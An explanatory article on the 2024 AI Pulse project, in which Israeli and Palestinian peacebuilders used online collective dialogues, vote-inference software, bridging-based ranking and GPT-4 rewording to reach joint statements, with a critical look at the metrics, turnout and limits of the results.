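# Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders

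## What was tried, and why among peacebuilders?

Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part in four online dialogues that aimed to find common ground between them. Peacebuilders are people who work in civil society to reduce conflict between the two peoples. Software picked out comments that seemed to have support on every side, and an AI language model reworded them. The participants then voted on the reworded comments. They belonged to three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. The organisers published ten of the reworded statements, each with at least 84% agreement in every group.

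*Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground*, by Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest account of the project. They presented the paper in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They believe theirs may be the first work to examine the use of language models to bridge divides during a high-stakes conflict. Researchers had previously studied such methods mostly in laboratories or on low-stakes questions.

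### The situation in early 2024

On October 7th, 2023, Hamas killed roughly 1,200 people and took more than 240 hostages, and Israel went to war in Gaza. Five months into the war, Alon-Lee Green of the Jewish-Arab movement Standing Together said at a panel that nearly 14,000 children had been killed in Gaza and more than 70% of homes destroyed (Harvard Gazette, *Finding middle way out of Gaza war*, 2024).

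Trust between Israelis and Palestinians had almost disappeared. In Tel Aviv University's *The Palestinian-Israeli Pulse, September 2024* (2024), a joint survey, 94% of Palestinians described Israeli Jews as untrustworthy, up from 86% in 2022, and 86% of Israeli Jews said the same of Palestinians. When asked to score the other side's humanity out of 100, Palestinians gave Israeli Jews an average of 6, and Israeli Jews gave Palestinians an average of 14.

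Vivian Silver, a founder of Women Wage Peace, died in the October 7th attack, and Al-Monitor (2023) found the movement badly shaken. Ghassan Khatib, who negotiated for the Palestinians in the early 1990s, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel-Hamas war* that he saw little common ground left between Israeli and Palestinian societies. Konya and colleagues write that tensions among the peacebuilders had intensified, and that the prevailing view was that a constructive joint dialogue was unlikely.

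This mattered beyond the peace groups because they take part in unofficial diplomacy. "Track 1" diplomacy is formal negotiation between governments. In "track 1.5", officials attend in an unofficial capacity, and in "track 2", governments need not take part at all. Unofficial meetings can continue when formal channels have closed, and people often speak more freely in them. Civil society peacebuilders typically convene and contribute to these meetings, so if those on the two sides can no longer talk, one of the few remaining channels is weakened too.

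### Why start with peacebuilders

The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of more than 160 peacebuilding organisations, ran the project under the name AI Pulse. ALLMEP reported that many people working for a ceasefire and the return of the hostages were wondering whether they had a partner for peace on the other side. The network wanted to find out, and it also wanted a common strategy and messages for its members.

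ALLMEP could also take the results to foreign governments, to which it represents Israeli and Palestinian civil society. *Hope for civil society efforts to restore Israeli-Palestinian trust* (Lynfield, 2024) reported that G7 leaders, meeting in Italy in June 2024, endorsed the role of grassroots links in preparing for later diplomacy. ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) treats that endorsement as a mandate for delivering the peacebuilders' joint demands. The organisers chose which topics to publish partly based on what the network could use.

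Peacebuilders were meant to be only the first cohort. The invitation promised a later round with the Israeli and Palestinian general publics, and ALLMEP's *AI Pulse* project page lists studies of those publics from February 2025 onwards.

Starting with peacebuilders makes agreement easier to find. Someone who joins a peace organisation has usually already accepted that the other side is worth talking to, and most people in either society might not agree. Oded Leshem, a political psychologist and one of the paper's authors, said on the Harvard Gazette panel that bilingual schools and Jewish-Arab solidarity movements are not mainstream in Israel. Konya and colleagues warn against reading the results as the views of the wider populations.

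Still, peacebuilders are unusually persistent, and they work under pressure. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported on a February and March 2025 survey of 221 activists from two joint Israeli-Palestinian organisations. Of these, 87% had not considered giving up their peace work after the violence escalated, while around 23% said that friends or relatives had tried to talk them out of it. The survey covered only two organisations and would have missed people who had already left.

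### Who did what

The dialogues used a platform from Remesh, an American company whose chief executive, Andrew Konya, is the paper's first author. Konya traces the idea for the company to conversations with Israeli and Palestinian friends during an outbreak of violence in late 2012. Both friends regretted that their governments could not negotiate peace on the people's behalf. In AlleyWatch's *This NYC Startup Will Help You Become a More Informed*, Konya recalled that he began to wonder whether a whole population could "speak as one". The first market he had in mind was customer and employee research.

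ALLMEP recruited the participants through its member organisations, and its leaders personally contacted the heads of some of them. Wasim Almasri of ALLMEP co-wrote the paper with Leshem of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Luke Thorburn of King's College London, Ariel Procaccia of Harvard, Lisa Schirch of Notre Dame and Michiel Bakker of MIT. A largely American and British team, which included Israelis and Palestinians, processed the data. The experts who checked the work along the way were ALLMEP staff and two academics with peacebuilding expertise.

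The people who describe the project are largely the people who ran it, and one of them heads the company that supplied the platform. Konya and colleagues call their March 2025 preprint "a case study, not research". They wanted to support a real peace effort and had few chances to run controlled experiments. No comparison group of peacebuilders went through a conventional dialogue.

### What a participant does

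Each live session began with a video call in which the organisers explained the purpose. Participants then clicked a link to Remesh, which looks like an online chat, and entered some details about themselves. There they took part in a collective dialogue, in which many people answer open questions in their own words and vote on each other's answers.

Each participant types an answer to a question on the screen. In the first three dialogues, for example, the organisers asked about "red lines", meaning acts so unacceptable that they might end the conversation. Participants then see some of each other's answers, vote to agree or disagree with them, and choose between pairs of them. Nobody has time to read every answer, so each person votes on a small sample and an algorithm estimates how they would have voted on the rest, which is called vote inference. After a few minutes, participants see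 what share of the group agreed with their own answer, along with a representative selection of other answers. The moderator sees the results live and can add unscripted questions.

A dialogue typically has around ten open questions and takes 15 minutes to an hour. In this project, the organisers reopened the dialogues for a few days where needed so that people who had missed the live session could take part. They held the final vote on the reworded statements separately.

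Although the format is called a dialogue, participants never reply to one another directly. It is closer to a survey in which the respondents write the answer options themselves. Some participants liked this. One told the organisers that it was possible to "share openly, without fear of being judged", and an ALLMEP leader stressed the value of anonymity for Palestinians, who face political and social risks when they work across the border. Others missed the human contact or found the pace too fast to think. One participant said that people needed to speak to each other and "see each other's faces".

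The United Nations has used the same platform for peacebuilding since 2020, holding more than 60 collective dialogues by Konya and colleagues' count. In October 2020, for example, UNSMIL, the UN mission in Libya, held a two-hour online dialogue with about 1,000 Libyans aged 18 to 30 before talks on the country's future. The following January, according to UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021), acting UN envoy Stephanie Williams held an online dialogue with 1,000 Libyans after a committee from the political talks met for four days in Geneva. Over 70% of the dialogue's participants judged the results of the Geneva meeting positive.

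Williams heard from one country's public to support an official process. The AI Pulse organisers wanted members of two societies at war to read and judge each other's words, outside any official negotiation. Konya and colleagues name language, mistrust and unequal numbers as practical problems with this.

### Language

The peacebuilders' native languages include Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English, and in the region both the choice of language and the choice of words are political. For example, the term "occupation" appears in participants' statements, but Konya and colleagues avoid it when writing in their own voice.

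The organisers ran each single-group dialogue in that group's language. The joint dialogue used all three languages, and Google Translate translated each answer into the other two as it came in. Experts had compared samples beforehand to choose the most accurate translation method, and the organisers asked participants to write clearly and concisely. But nobody checked the translations during the live session, so participants could have voted on inaccurate versions of each other's answers.

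### Unequal numbers

The organisers expected more people from one side than from the other, and they did not want to turn anyone away to balance the groups. By their best estimate, 138 people engaged with the joint dialogue: 109 Israeli Jews, 17 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 12 Palestinian citizens of Israel. Under a simple headcount, a statement that every Israeli Jew supported and everyone else rejected would have had 79% approval.

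They therefore needed to score statements in a way that a large group could not dominate. Bridging-based ranking, a family of methods that Aviv Ovadya set out in a 2022 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, does this by favoring what wins approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Most ranking systems favor whatever gets the most approval or attention in total. Ovadya has written on the subject with Thorburn but is not an author of the peacebuilding paper.

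The practice is older than the 2022 report. An Australian policy forum, YourView, used a version in 2012. Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements about a public issue, later adopted a version independently, and so did the social media platform X for its Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. X shows a note publicly only if (roughly) people on both sides of a political divide rate it as helpful.

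The drawback of giving groups equal influence is that members of smaller groups have more influence than members of larger ones. In the joint dialogue, a dozen Palestinian citizens of Israel could count for as much as 109 Israeli Jews.

### Mistrust, and the order of the dialogues

A failed joint dialogue could have deepened the division it was meant to bridge. So the organisers began with a "uninational" phase, in which each group worked out what its own members agreed on. They shared the results with the other groups, hoping to make people more willing to take part in what came next. Between dialogues, a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders met to discuss the results and prepare the next set of questions.

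| Dialogue | Live session (2024) | Group | Engaged participants (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 April | Israeli Jews | 70 |
| 2 | 2 May | Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza | 28 |
| 3 | 16 May | Palestinian citizens of Israel | 13 |
| 4 | 8 July | All three groups | 138 |

The dates for the first three dialogues come from the invitation, which also set the joint session for 29 May. ALLMEP's *AI Pulse* (2024), a later recruitment notice, dates it to 8 July. The participant figures are approximate because everyone was anonymous and the organisers could not tell whether someone had come back. A few people also joined a session meant for another group.

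Whichever group went first had to speak without having heard anything encouraging from the others. The organisers decided that Israeli Jews should go first because of the imbalance of power between the two sides. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, the other major group, went next, then Palestinian citizens of Israel, and finally everyone together.

Konya and colleagues decided against a two-way split between Israelis and Palestinians because Palestinian citizens of Israel may not fully identify with either side and risked being marginalised. The polling supports that decision. In the Tel Aviv University survey, which calls this group "Israeli Arabs", 64% of them said that Israeli Jews can be trusted. 72% of them supported a two-state solution, compared with 40% of Palestinians and 21% of Israeli Jews.

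Konya and colleagues credit the single-group phase with restoring some trust, and an ALLMEP leader valued it for giving people room to define their priorities before they met the other side. However, the paper reports no before-and-after measurement of trust, and its attendance figures are mixed. The number of engaged Israeli Jews rose from 68 in the first dialogue to 109 in the joint one. Among Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, about as many people logged on to the joint dialogue as to their own (29 and 31), but the number engaged fell from 28 to 17. They may have been wary of the other side, short of time or struggling with their internet connections, but participants were anonymous, so there was no way to follow up.

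## How were participants' comments turned into joint statements?

The organisers each time held a collective dialogue, ranked the answers, used a language model to reword the highest-ranked ones as "collective statements", and put these to a final vote. Each cycle took a few weeks.

### Estimating the votes nobody cast

If all 138 people in the joint dialogue answered a question, finding out whether each person agreed with each answer would take about 19,000 votes. They had only a few minutes, so vote inference had to fill in the votes they did not cast.

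Film recommendations work in a similar way. If two people have liked the same films, one person's opinion of a new film is evidence about the other's. *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Varga and colleagues, 2019) described an early version from Remesh and the United Nations. The model gives each participant a score for every answer, and a higher score means the participant is more likely to agree with it. The gap between two answers' scores determines how likely the participant is to choose one over the other, so the model can learn from both agreement votes and choices between pairs. Many different tables of scores would fit the votes cast, and the model favours those in which a few patterns of opinion account for most of the differences between people.

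They tested it on 111 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In four minutes, the average question drew 136 answers, about 1,500 agreement votes (roughly 10% of the possible total), and about as many choices between pairs of answers. Once an answer had around 15 votes of either kind, the model predicted the missing agreement votes with 70–80% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Further votes improved the accuracy only a little.

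The peacebuilding project used a later method, which Konya, Qiu and colleagues described in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (2022). They combined this kind of statistical model with a language model, so that patterns learned from one group, topic or language could help with predictions in another. They found that the number of votes needed from each person stays constant as the numbers of people and answers grow. Revel and Pénigaud, in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), give the method's reported accuracy as 75 to 80%.

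The model gets one vote in four or five wrong, but the next step uses only the share of each group that agrees, and individual errors partly cancel out in that share. In the 2019 test, the model's estimate of its uncertainty about the share of all 111 people was 1.5 percentage points.

The test result is less reassuring for a small group. If people in the joint dialogue voted at the same rate as in the test, the 12 Palestinian citizens of Israel together cast about one agreement vote on each answer, and the software predicted the other 11. A single wrong prediction would then change the group's agreement by about 8 percentage points. The errors might not cancel out if the model had learned mostly from the votes of Israeli Jews. Konya and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the peacebuilders' own dialogues.

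Live machine translation added another source of error, because votes on a badly translated answer fed into the estimates like any others.

### Two ways to rank the answers

The organisers ranked the answers in two ways. The simpler one is max-min agreement. For each answer, they calculated the share of each group that agreed, using both real and estimated votes, and took the lowest share as the score.

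In an invented example, 95% of a group of 60 people agree with an answer, as do 90% of a group of 20 and 40% of another group of 20. The answer has 83% support overall, but its max-min agreement is only 40%, the lowest of the three group figures. An answer with 70% support in every group would be less popular overall but would rank far higher on max-min agreement.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) compares this scoring method to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare, with groups in place of individuals. According to the paper, the method's main weaknesses are that it ignores the size of each group and that the group that agrees least determines the score by itself.

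A high rank may also reflect very little support. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, with each party united. One Republican and one Democrat agree on a couple of issues. If nothing else has support in both parties, those issues rank highest, although they represent hardly anyone. The organisers set a minimum score, which prevents this, but they do not say what it was. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar project with the American public that used a minimum of about 50%.

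The organisers could also apply max-min agreement to subgroups, such as men and women or religious and secular people. But each extra subgroup is another chance for one bad estimate to sink a good answer. They therefore added a second method, which comes from X's Community Notes. It models each vote, counted as 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, as a sum:

vote ≈ overall mean + person's tendency + statement's intercept + (person's factor × statement's factor)

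The overall mean reflects how readily people agree with statements in general. The person's tendency adjusts for someone who agrees more or less often than average. The two factors capture the main disagreement among the voters, with positive factors for people on one side and negative factors for people on the other. A statement that appeals to the positive side also has a positive factor, so multiplying the two factors raises the predicted vote on that side and lowers it on the other. The intercept is the support that remains after accounting for the other terms. The software adjusts all these numbers at once to fit the votes as closely as possible, with a penalty for extreme values.

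A good bridging statement has a high intercept and a factor, or slant, near zero. The organisers measured how far each statement lay from an ideal point with slant 0 and intercept 2, and kept those within a certain distance. Suppose one statement has an intercept of 1.2 and a slant of 0.1. By Pythagoras' theorem, it lies √(0.1² + 0.8²) = 0.81 from the ideal. Another statement has a higher intercept, 1.5, but its slant of 1.4 puts it farther away, at √(1.4² + 0.5²) = 1.49. Small slants add very little to the distance. With no slant, the first statement would still be 0.80 away.

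This second method finds the main line of disagreement in the votes rather than using participants' descriptions of themselves, so one bad estimate for a subgroup cannot exclude a statement. But that line may not separate Israelis from Palestinians. About four in five people in the joint dialogue were Israeli Jews, so the strongest pattern in the votes could have been a disagreement among them. Revel and Pénigaud also doubt the method because, as they understand the algorithm, it tends to sort people into opposing camps even when the votes show no such division.

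The organisers kept every statement that passed either test. This was sensible because participants could still reject a weak statement in the final vote, but they could not vote for a good one that had already been left out.

### Rewording by language model

The bridging statements could repeat each other or combine several ideas, so the organisers used a language model to edit them in two stages.

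The researchers first gave the model the original question and the bridging statements, and told it to list all the unique ideas as very short bullet points. They then gave it the question, the statements and the list, and told it to write a set of statements without repeating any idea. Suppose three participants had written "Rebuild the schools first", "Our children need their schools back" and "Open the schools and let the aid trucks through". The first step should list two ideas, schools and aid, and the second should produce a clear sentence on each.

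The organisers wanted to keep the participants' own words and phrases as far as possible. Paraphrasing politically loaded terms to make them smoother or more neutral could change what people were agreeing to. In the joint dialogue, the organisers instructed the model to write statements that were concise but not vague, in a voice and tone similar to the participants'.

The instructions for the single-group dialogues were longer and defined an "outcome" and a "value", with examples of each. Some examples came from earlier work on AI assistants and had little to do with the conflict. One sample outcome was that "the user" goes out for a wonderful run. The sample values were empathy, respect and not judging others. The organisers told the model not to copy the examples word for word, but they could still have nudged it towards similar values.

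Earlier versions of the process had worked well in English, but the organisers did not know whether to write the instructions in English or in the participants' languages. They ran two small tests, one for Hebrew and one for Palestinian Arabic. Native speakers with experience of writing prompts translated the English instructions and examples. The organisers then ran several mixtures of English and translated text on a set of plausible bridging statements. Other native speakers, who did not know which mixture had produced each result, judged which results best reflected the content, culture and language of the originals. In every case they preferred the results from instructions and examples written entirely in their own language, and the organisers used that version for the single-group dialogues.

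Konya and colleagues call these "micro-experiments" and do not report how many reviewers took part. They ran similar tests for the joint dialogue but do not describe the results. They wrote the final instructions for that dialogue mainly in English and asked for each statement in all three languages.

The single-group dialogues used an April 2024 version of GPT-4, and the joint dialogue used a January 2024 preview. Far more capable models have since replaced both, so the preference for native-language instructions might not hold today.

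Konya and colleagues estimate that the rewording took a few hours, whereas negotiating a politically sensitive text among many parties can take months. This made it practical to run four dialogues in a row. Native speakers checked the model's statements against the originals and across the three languages, and corrected them where needed. A group with members from all sides then had to accept the list as fair.

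This was one of three joint reviews in each cycle. Reviewers from both sides also checked every message and question for participants before a dialogue began, and checked the results after the final vote. The organisers don't mention a joint review of the ranking, where the choice of minimum scores determined which answers were kept, although the technical team included Israelis and Palestinians.

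### The final vote

By this stage, producing a collective statement had involved estimated votes, two ranking formulas, a language model and several rounds of human editing. Any of these could have distorted what participants meant, and a participant who distrusted the other side had little reason to accept the result without evidence.

The organisers asked all participants to vote on every collective statement by rating it on a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and by ranking the statements in order of agreement. The ranking mattered because people can agree with five statements and still care much more about one of them. The organisers did not estimate any votes or reword the statements further, and the same ballots would always give the same result.

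Konya and colleagues call this vote a critical step in strengthening the legitimacy of the results. Israelis and Palestinians could accept the count without trusting any AI estimate, and they could vote down any statement in which the model had misrepresented their views. Konya and colleagues used a direct public vote in their 2024 project for the same reason, to catch anything the language model or the experts had changed. In the peacebuilding project, they also relied on expert checks, openness with participants and the joint reviews, since even the appearance of bias at an earlier step could undermine the results.

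The vote can show that a statement should not be on the list, but not that an idea is missing from it. For example, if the software wrongly predicted that Israeli Jews would reject a comment that mattered greatly to Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, the comment would rank too low and nobody would vote on it again.

Ovadya (2023), in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, says that such systems should give every response a fair chance to be heard by the group and judged the best. Estimated votes make that harder to guarantee. People also remove ideas by hand. In the 2023 project on policies for AI assistants, Konya and colleagues typically chose 7 to 15 clauses from the 30 to 40 that the language model drafted. They do not report how many ideas were dropped at each step in the work with the peacebuilders.

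Participants also could not amend a statement in the final vote; they could only accept or reject it as written. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which uses language models to write group statements, does allow amendments. As Revel and Pénigaud describe it, participants write revisions of the winning statement, and the system uses them to produce new versions for another vote.

### Counting the final votes

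The organisers scored the final vote in the joint dialogue with three equal-power metrics, which give each group the same influence no matter how many of its members vote.

The first was max-min agreement again, this time with real votes only. A participant counted as agreeing if they chose "agree" or "strongly agree".

The second was the Dowdall score, which uses the rankings. A statement earns 1 point when a participant ranks it first, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third, and so on. Its score within a group is the average points per participant. With five statements, the score runs from 0.2, if everyone ranks the statement last, to 1, if everyone ranks it first. First places count heavily, since a statement loses half a point when it falls from first to second but only a twentieth when it falls from fourth to fifth.

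To give the groups equal power, the organisers calculated each group's score separately and averaged the three. Suppose a group of 60 all rank a statement first, a group of 20 all rank it second, and another group of 20 all rank it fifth. The group scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the equal-power score is 0.57. If every person counted equally, it would be 0.74.

The third metric was the instant-runoff rank. In each round, the organisers calculated the share of each group that put each remaining statement first, then averaged the three groups' shares. They eliminated the statement with the lowest average and repeated the process with the rest. Of five statements, the first eliminated ranks fifth and the last remaining ranks first.

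The two methods can rank statements differently. A statement that most people place second, and hardly anyone first, gets many Dowdall points but may be eliminated in the first round of a runoff. Unlike a rank, the Dowdall score also shows how large the gaps between statements are.

Both ranking scores averaged the three groups equally, so the two Palestinian groups together held two thirds of the weight. With only two groups, Israeli Jews and Palestinians, each would have held half.

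That choice can change which statement wins. In this invented example, groups B and C hold the same views, and the only question is whether to count them separately:

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average of three groups | Average with B and C merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The second statement wins with three groups, and the first wins with two, although nobody has changed their vote.

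Max-min agreement also depends on how participants are divided into groups. If 16 of 17 people in one group agree with a statement and 6 of 12 in another, its max-min agreement is 50%, the lower of the two shares. If the two groups are merged, 22 of 29 people agree, or 76%. Splitting a group can never raise a statement's max-min agreement, because at least one of the parts will have a level of agreement no higher than the whole group's. Finer divisions therefore make a stricter test, but they leave fewer people in each group, so one person's vote can decide the result.

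Even with the groups fixed, there are many reasonable ways to combine their levels of agreement. Konya and colleagues proposed a general formula in 2023 with two settings, one for how much a group's size counts and one for how much extra weight goes to the groups that agree least. In the earlier example, agreement was 95%, 90% and 40% in groups of 60, 20 and 20. Counting every person equally gives 83%, weighting each group by the square root of its size gives 79%, and weighting the groups equally gives 75%. With the second setting at its maximum, only the group that agrees least counts, and the score is 40%. Konya and colleagues considered the best choice an open question and said it may depend on the situation.

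## What did the participants agree on, and how much does it show?

### Red lines, values and visions

About 100 peacebuilders took part in the single-group phase. The organisers asked each group what its members would not accept from the other side ("outgroup" red lines) and what they would not do themselves ("ingroup" red lines). If one side rules out in advance what the other fears most, the other side has a reason to start talking.

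Some of the limits the two sides set matched closely. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza listed a "call for forced displacement" among the things they would not accept, and Israeli Jews had already listed "talk about deporting Palestinians" among the things they would not do. Konya and colleagues found that for each of the top three things either side would not accept from the other, the other side had listed something related that it would not do.

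They chose the pairs themselves, and some match only loosely. For example, Palestinians would not accept support for the war in Gaza, or the view that the Israeli army is moral. The paired Israeli red line is harming Palestinian civilians, but many supporters of the army would say they oppose that too.

Israeli Jews would not accept any justification of the October 7th attack. When the Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed this red line, there was strong concern that it would also stop people from explaining why the attack happened. They agreed that people could explain the attack by giving a neutral account of its causes, but could not justify it by claiming it was morally right. Konya and colleagues found this distinction useful for many later statements. It came from a conversation among a few people, not from the votes or the language model.

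After all three dialogues, the organisers compared the groups' statements and found three shared values (peace, equality and human life) and three shared visions (independence, safety and prosperity). These labels are broad enough to cover different aims under "independence": Israeli Jews wanted two democratic countries that cooperate on security and the economy, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza wanted an independent Palestinian state, and Palestinian citizens of Israel wanted recognition of the State of Palestine. All three aims imply a Palestinian state, but only the Israeli Jews' statement includes cooperation.

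ALLMEP reported that "peace and human life" was the top value in every group, with support from 99% of Israeli Jews, 92% of Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 100% of Palestinian citizens of Israel. At least 97% of each group wanted the war to end, with peace and regional stability. Agreement on both points is unsurprising among peacebuilders.

### The ten joint statements

The joint dialogue covered a range of topics, but the organisers published scores only for demands to world leaders and messages to people living in the region.

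| Addressed to | Collective statement | Max-min agreement | Dowdall score | Runoff rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders | An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 | 1 |
| World leaders | Recognize both sides' trauma | 93% | 0.27 | 2 |
| World leaders | Create an international fund to build foundations for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 0.33 | 3 |
| World leaders | Include civil society and NGOs in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 0.29 | 4 |
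| World leaders | Create a globalized coalition to assist Gaza's reconstruction | 90% | 0.31 | 5 |
| Residents | We all must condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 0.50 | 1 |
| Residents | We must all demand the end of occupation and settlement expansion | 92% | 0.49 | 2 |
| Residents | We must pressure governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 84% | 0.47 | 3 |
| Residents | We all must recognize the right of self-determination for both peoples | 96% | 0.43 | 4 |
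| Residents | We must create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 0.20 | 5 |

The clearest result is the priority participants gave to a ceasefire and hostage release. Four other demands had similar levels of agreement, but participants ranked this one far ahead. Its Dowdall score of 0.88 means that between 76% and 88% put it first, averaging the three groups equally. Konya and colleagues write that it was "universally ranked first", which cannot mean by every participant, since the score would then be 1.

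The statement also combines two demands, so we can't tell from the vote how much support each would have received alone. Some people may have cared mainly about the ceasefire and others mainly about the hostages. Combining the demands may have made the statement acceptable to everyone, as often happens in negotiations.

The runoff ranks of the other demands are much less certain. The ceasefire was never eliminated, so ballots that put it first never passed to another statement. The remaining ballots, at most about a quarter of the weighted vote, decided second to fifth place. This may explain why recognizing both sides' trauma came second in the runoff but had the lowest Dowdall score. A few people probably put it first while many put it near the bottom.

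The Dowdall scores seem to contain an error. When everyone ranks five statements, the scores should add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28. The published scores add up to 2.08 for the demands and 2.09 for the messages. Allowing for rounding, those are the totals you would get if last place counted as 0 instead of 1/5. Correcting this could add at most 0.2 to any score. The ceasefire would still be first among the demands and the regional coalition last among the messages, but the other statements are close enough that their order could change.

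### How many people voted

About 138 people engaged with the joint dialogue, but only 71 voted on all ten statements: 50 Israeli Jews, 14 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 7 Palestinian citizens of Israel. People who disliked the dialogue may have been less likely to come back for the vote.

Konya and colleagues withheld each group's results in the joint vote because they feared that someone could use them to sow division. Some of those results can still be worked out from the published scores, assuming the scores come from those 71 people. The lowest score, 84%, is possible only for the Israeli Jews, with 42 of the 50 agreeing. The 92% for ending occupation and settlement expansion must also be theirs, with 46 of the 50 agreeing. Nine statements scored above 86%. All seven Palestinian citizens of Israel must have agreed with each of the nine, since six out of seven is only 86%,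 and so must at least 13 of the 14 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

The groups were nearly unanimous but small. If the 50 Israeli Jews had been a random sample of Israeli Jewish peacebuilders, agreement by 42 of them would give a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 92%. Even agreement by seven out of seven people would be compatible with a true level as low as 65%. The participants were not a random sample, though, because they chose to take part and then chose to vote.

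Other accounts give larger numbers. ALLMEP reported "over 140" participants in its October 2024 summary and "hundreds" in an article on its website. Paris Peace Forum's *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025) gives a total of 420 peacebuilders. The engaged participants in all four dialogues add up to only 249, even with many people counted more than once. The larger figures may include everyone who logged on, or participants in later dialogues.

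### What the high scores show

Konya and colleagues compare their results with those of citizens' assemblies, whose recommendations generally have 60–95% support. The comparison understates the project's results in one respect, because the assemblies' figures measure overall support, not max-min agreement. But citizens' assemblies usually recruit ordinary people by lottery and ask them about detailed policies, whereas these participants were all peacebuilders and voted on statements of a few words.

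The participants also voted on a list that the software had already filtered for agreement. High scores show that the filter worked, or at least did not fail badly, but they don't measure how much the participants agreed on in general. It would have helped to include some statements that the software predicted would score low. If those had also scored 90%, the filter would have added little.

The scores don't show that the process created any agreement, because there was no control group. A simple poll on a list drafted by ALLMEP's staff might have produced much the same demands. An ALLMEP leader told Konya and colleagues that without the process, "our conversations would be smaller and fragmented," which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

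The organisers chose topics that ALLMEP could use, and they did not publish the statements on the peacebuilders' own strategy, although 66 people voted on all of those. This was reasonable for a peace project, but it means the ten published statements are not a fair sample of what the participants thought.

The wording also differs slightly between languages, so people voting in different languages were not agreeing to quite the same thing. In English and Arabic, the statement on occupation is that everyone must "demand" its end, while the Hebrew verb is closer to "call for". The Hebrew version of the statement on pressuring governments refers to "leaderships", which could include leaders outside government.

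The text changed again after the vote, when the organisers combined the five demands into a joint letter for use in advocacy. Participants had voted to include civil society in "peacebuilding discussions", but the letter calls for its inclusion in "all peacebuilding and diplomatic discussions". They did not vote on this stronger wording, though ALLMEP had long wanted a role in diplomacy and its members may well have supported the change.

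### Agreement on vague statements

Konya and colleagues warn that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones. A method that rewards only agreement will tend to favour statements too vague to be the basis of a peace agreement. They suggest developing an automatic measure of how concrete a statement is and using it alongside the agreement scores.

The statement with the highest max-min agreement, 96%, was that both peoples have a right to self-determination. It does not mention borders, Jerusalem or refugees, so two people could accept it and still disagree about all three. But participants also agreed on an immediate ceasefire, which was a specific demand in July 2024, and on ending the occupation, which is a divisive demand in Israel.

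Another approach is to ask about whole packages of terms, so that people can accept something they dislike in return for something they want. King's College London's *Research identifies set of peace agreements preferable for majority on both sides* describes a survey of Israelis and Palestinians that did this. Of 256 possible agreements, the researchers found 55 that both sides preferred to the status quo. They found far fewer among people exposed to violence.

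*Argumentation for Common Ground* (Cavatorta and Rago, August 2026) built on that survey with a method that also takes account of people's reasons. Reasons count for or against each term, and terms count for or against each package. Every package starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the arguments from both sides move it up or down. A package that ends above 0.5 is a possible agreement.

In the paper's example, an Israeli wants Palestinians to recognise Israel and opposes a freeze on settlement building, while a Palestinian wants the freeze and opposes recognition. If they voted on each term separately, both would fail. But each cares more about getting their own term than about blocking the other's, so the package with both terms scores highest.

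However, a package with recognition and no freeze also passes, even though the Palestinian likes it least of the four possible packages. Strong support on one side has outweighed rejection on the other, which max-min agreement is designed to prevent.

Cavatorta and Rago tested the method on packages made from eight terms, including a Palestinian state with land swaps and a shared capital in Jerusalem. They compared its ranking of 64 packages with one based on the answers of 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians. The correlation was 0.448, where 1 would mean an identical order. A majority of the combined respondents preferred 56 of the 64 packages to the status quo. The method approved 63, so approving every package would have been about as accurate. Cavatorta and Rago describe the experiments as preliminary.

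### Disagreements and unequal power

The peacebuilders also disagreed about what mattered most. According to ALLMEP, Jewish Israelis emphasised building relationships and addressing trauma, while Palestinians focused on structural issues such as justice, self-determination and ending the occupation. ALLMEP argues that these priorities are compatible and that a good strategy would address both.

Participants were also divided on strategy. While 53% preferred "top-leveraging" (using grassroots movements to put pressure on decision-makers), 42% preferred "ground-building" (building public support so that diplomacy can succeed once leaders are ready). Men were more likely than women to prefer top-leveraging (60% and 50%). Since half of the women preferred top-leveraging, at most an equal share could have preferred ground-building, although ALLMEP's website article describes women as favouring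 it. The division over strategy may also help explain why pressuring governments had the lowest agreement of the ten statements.

The difference between relational and structural priorities raises the objection that searching for common ground may favour the more powerful side. If Israelis reject a Palestinian demand, its max-min agreement is low and it is left off the list, while the status quo continues whether or not anyone agrees to it. Better relations might also make Palestinians less inclined to press for change, or make Israelis feel that they have already done their part.

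The results partly support this objection. None of the five demands to world leaders mentions occupation or self-determination, although foreign governments may have more leverage over these than the region's residents do. Both appear only in the messages to residents, but at least 92% of every group agreed with the messages that mention them. The process therefore did not filter out the Palestinians' structural priorities, at least among Israelis who were already peacebuilders.

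The organisers tried to guard against the imbalance through the order of the dialogues, the equal-power metrics and the joint reviews. An ALLMEP leader told Konya and colleagues that people could take part "without compromising their experiences or red lines".

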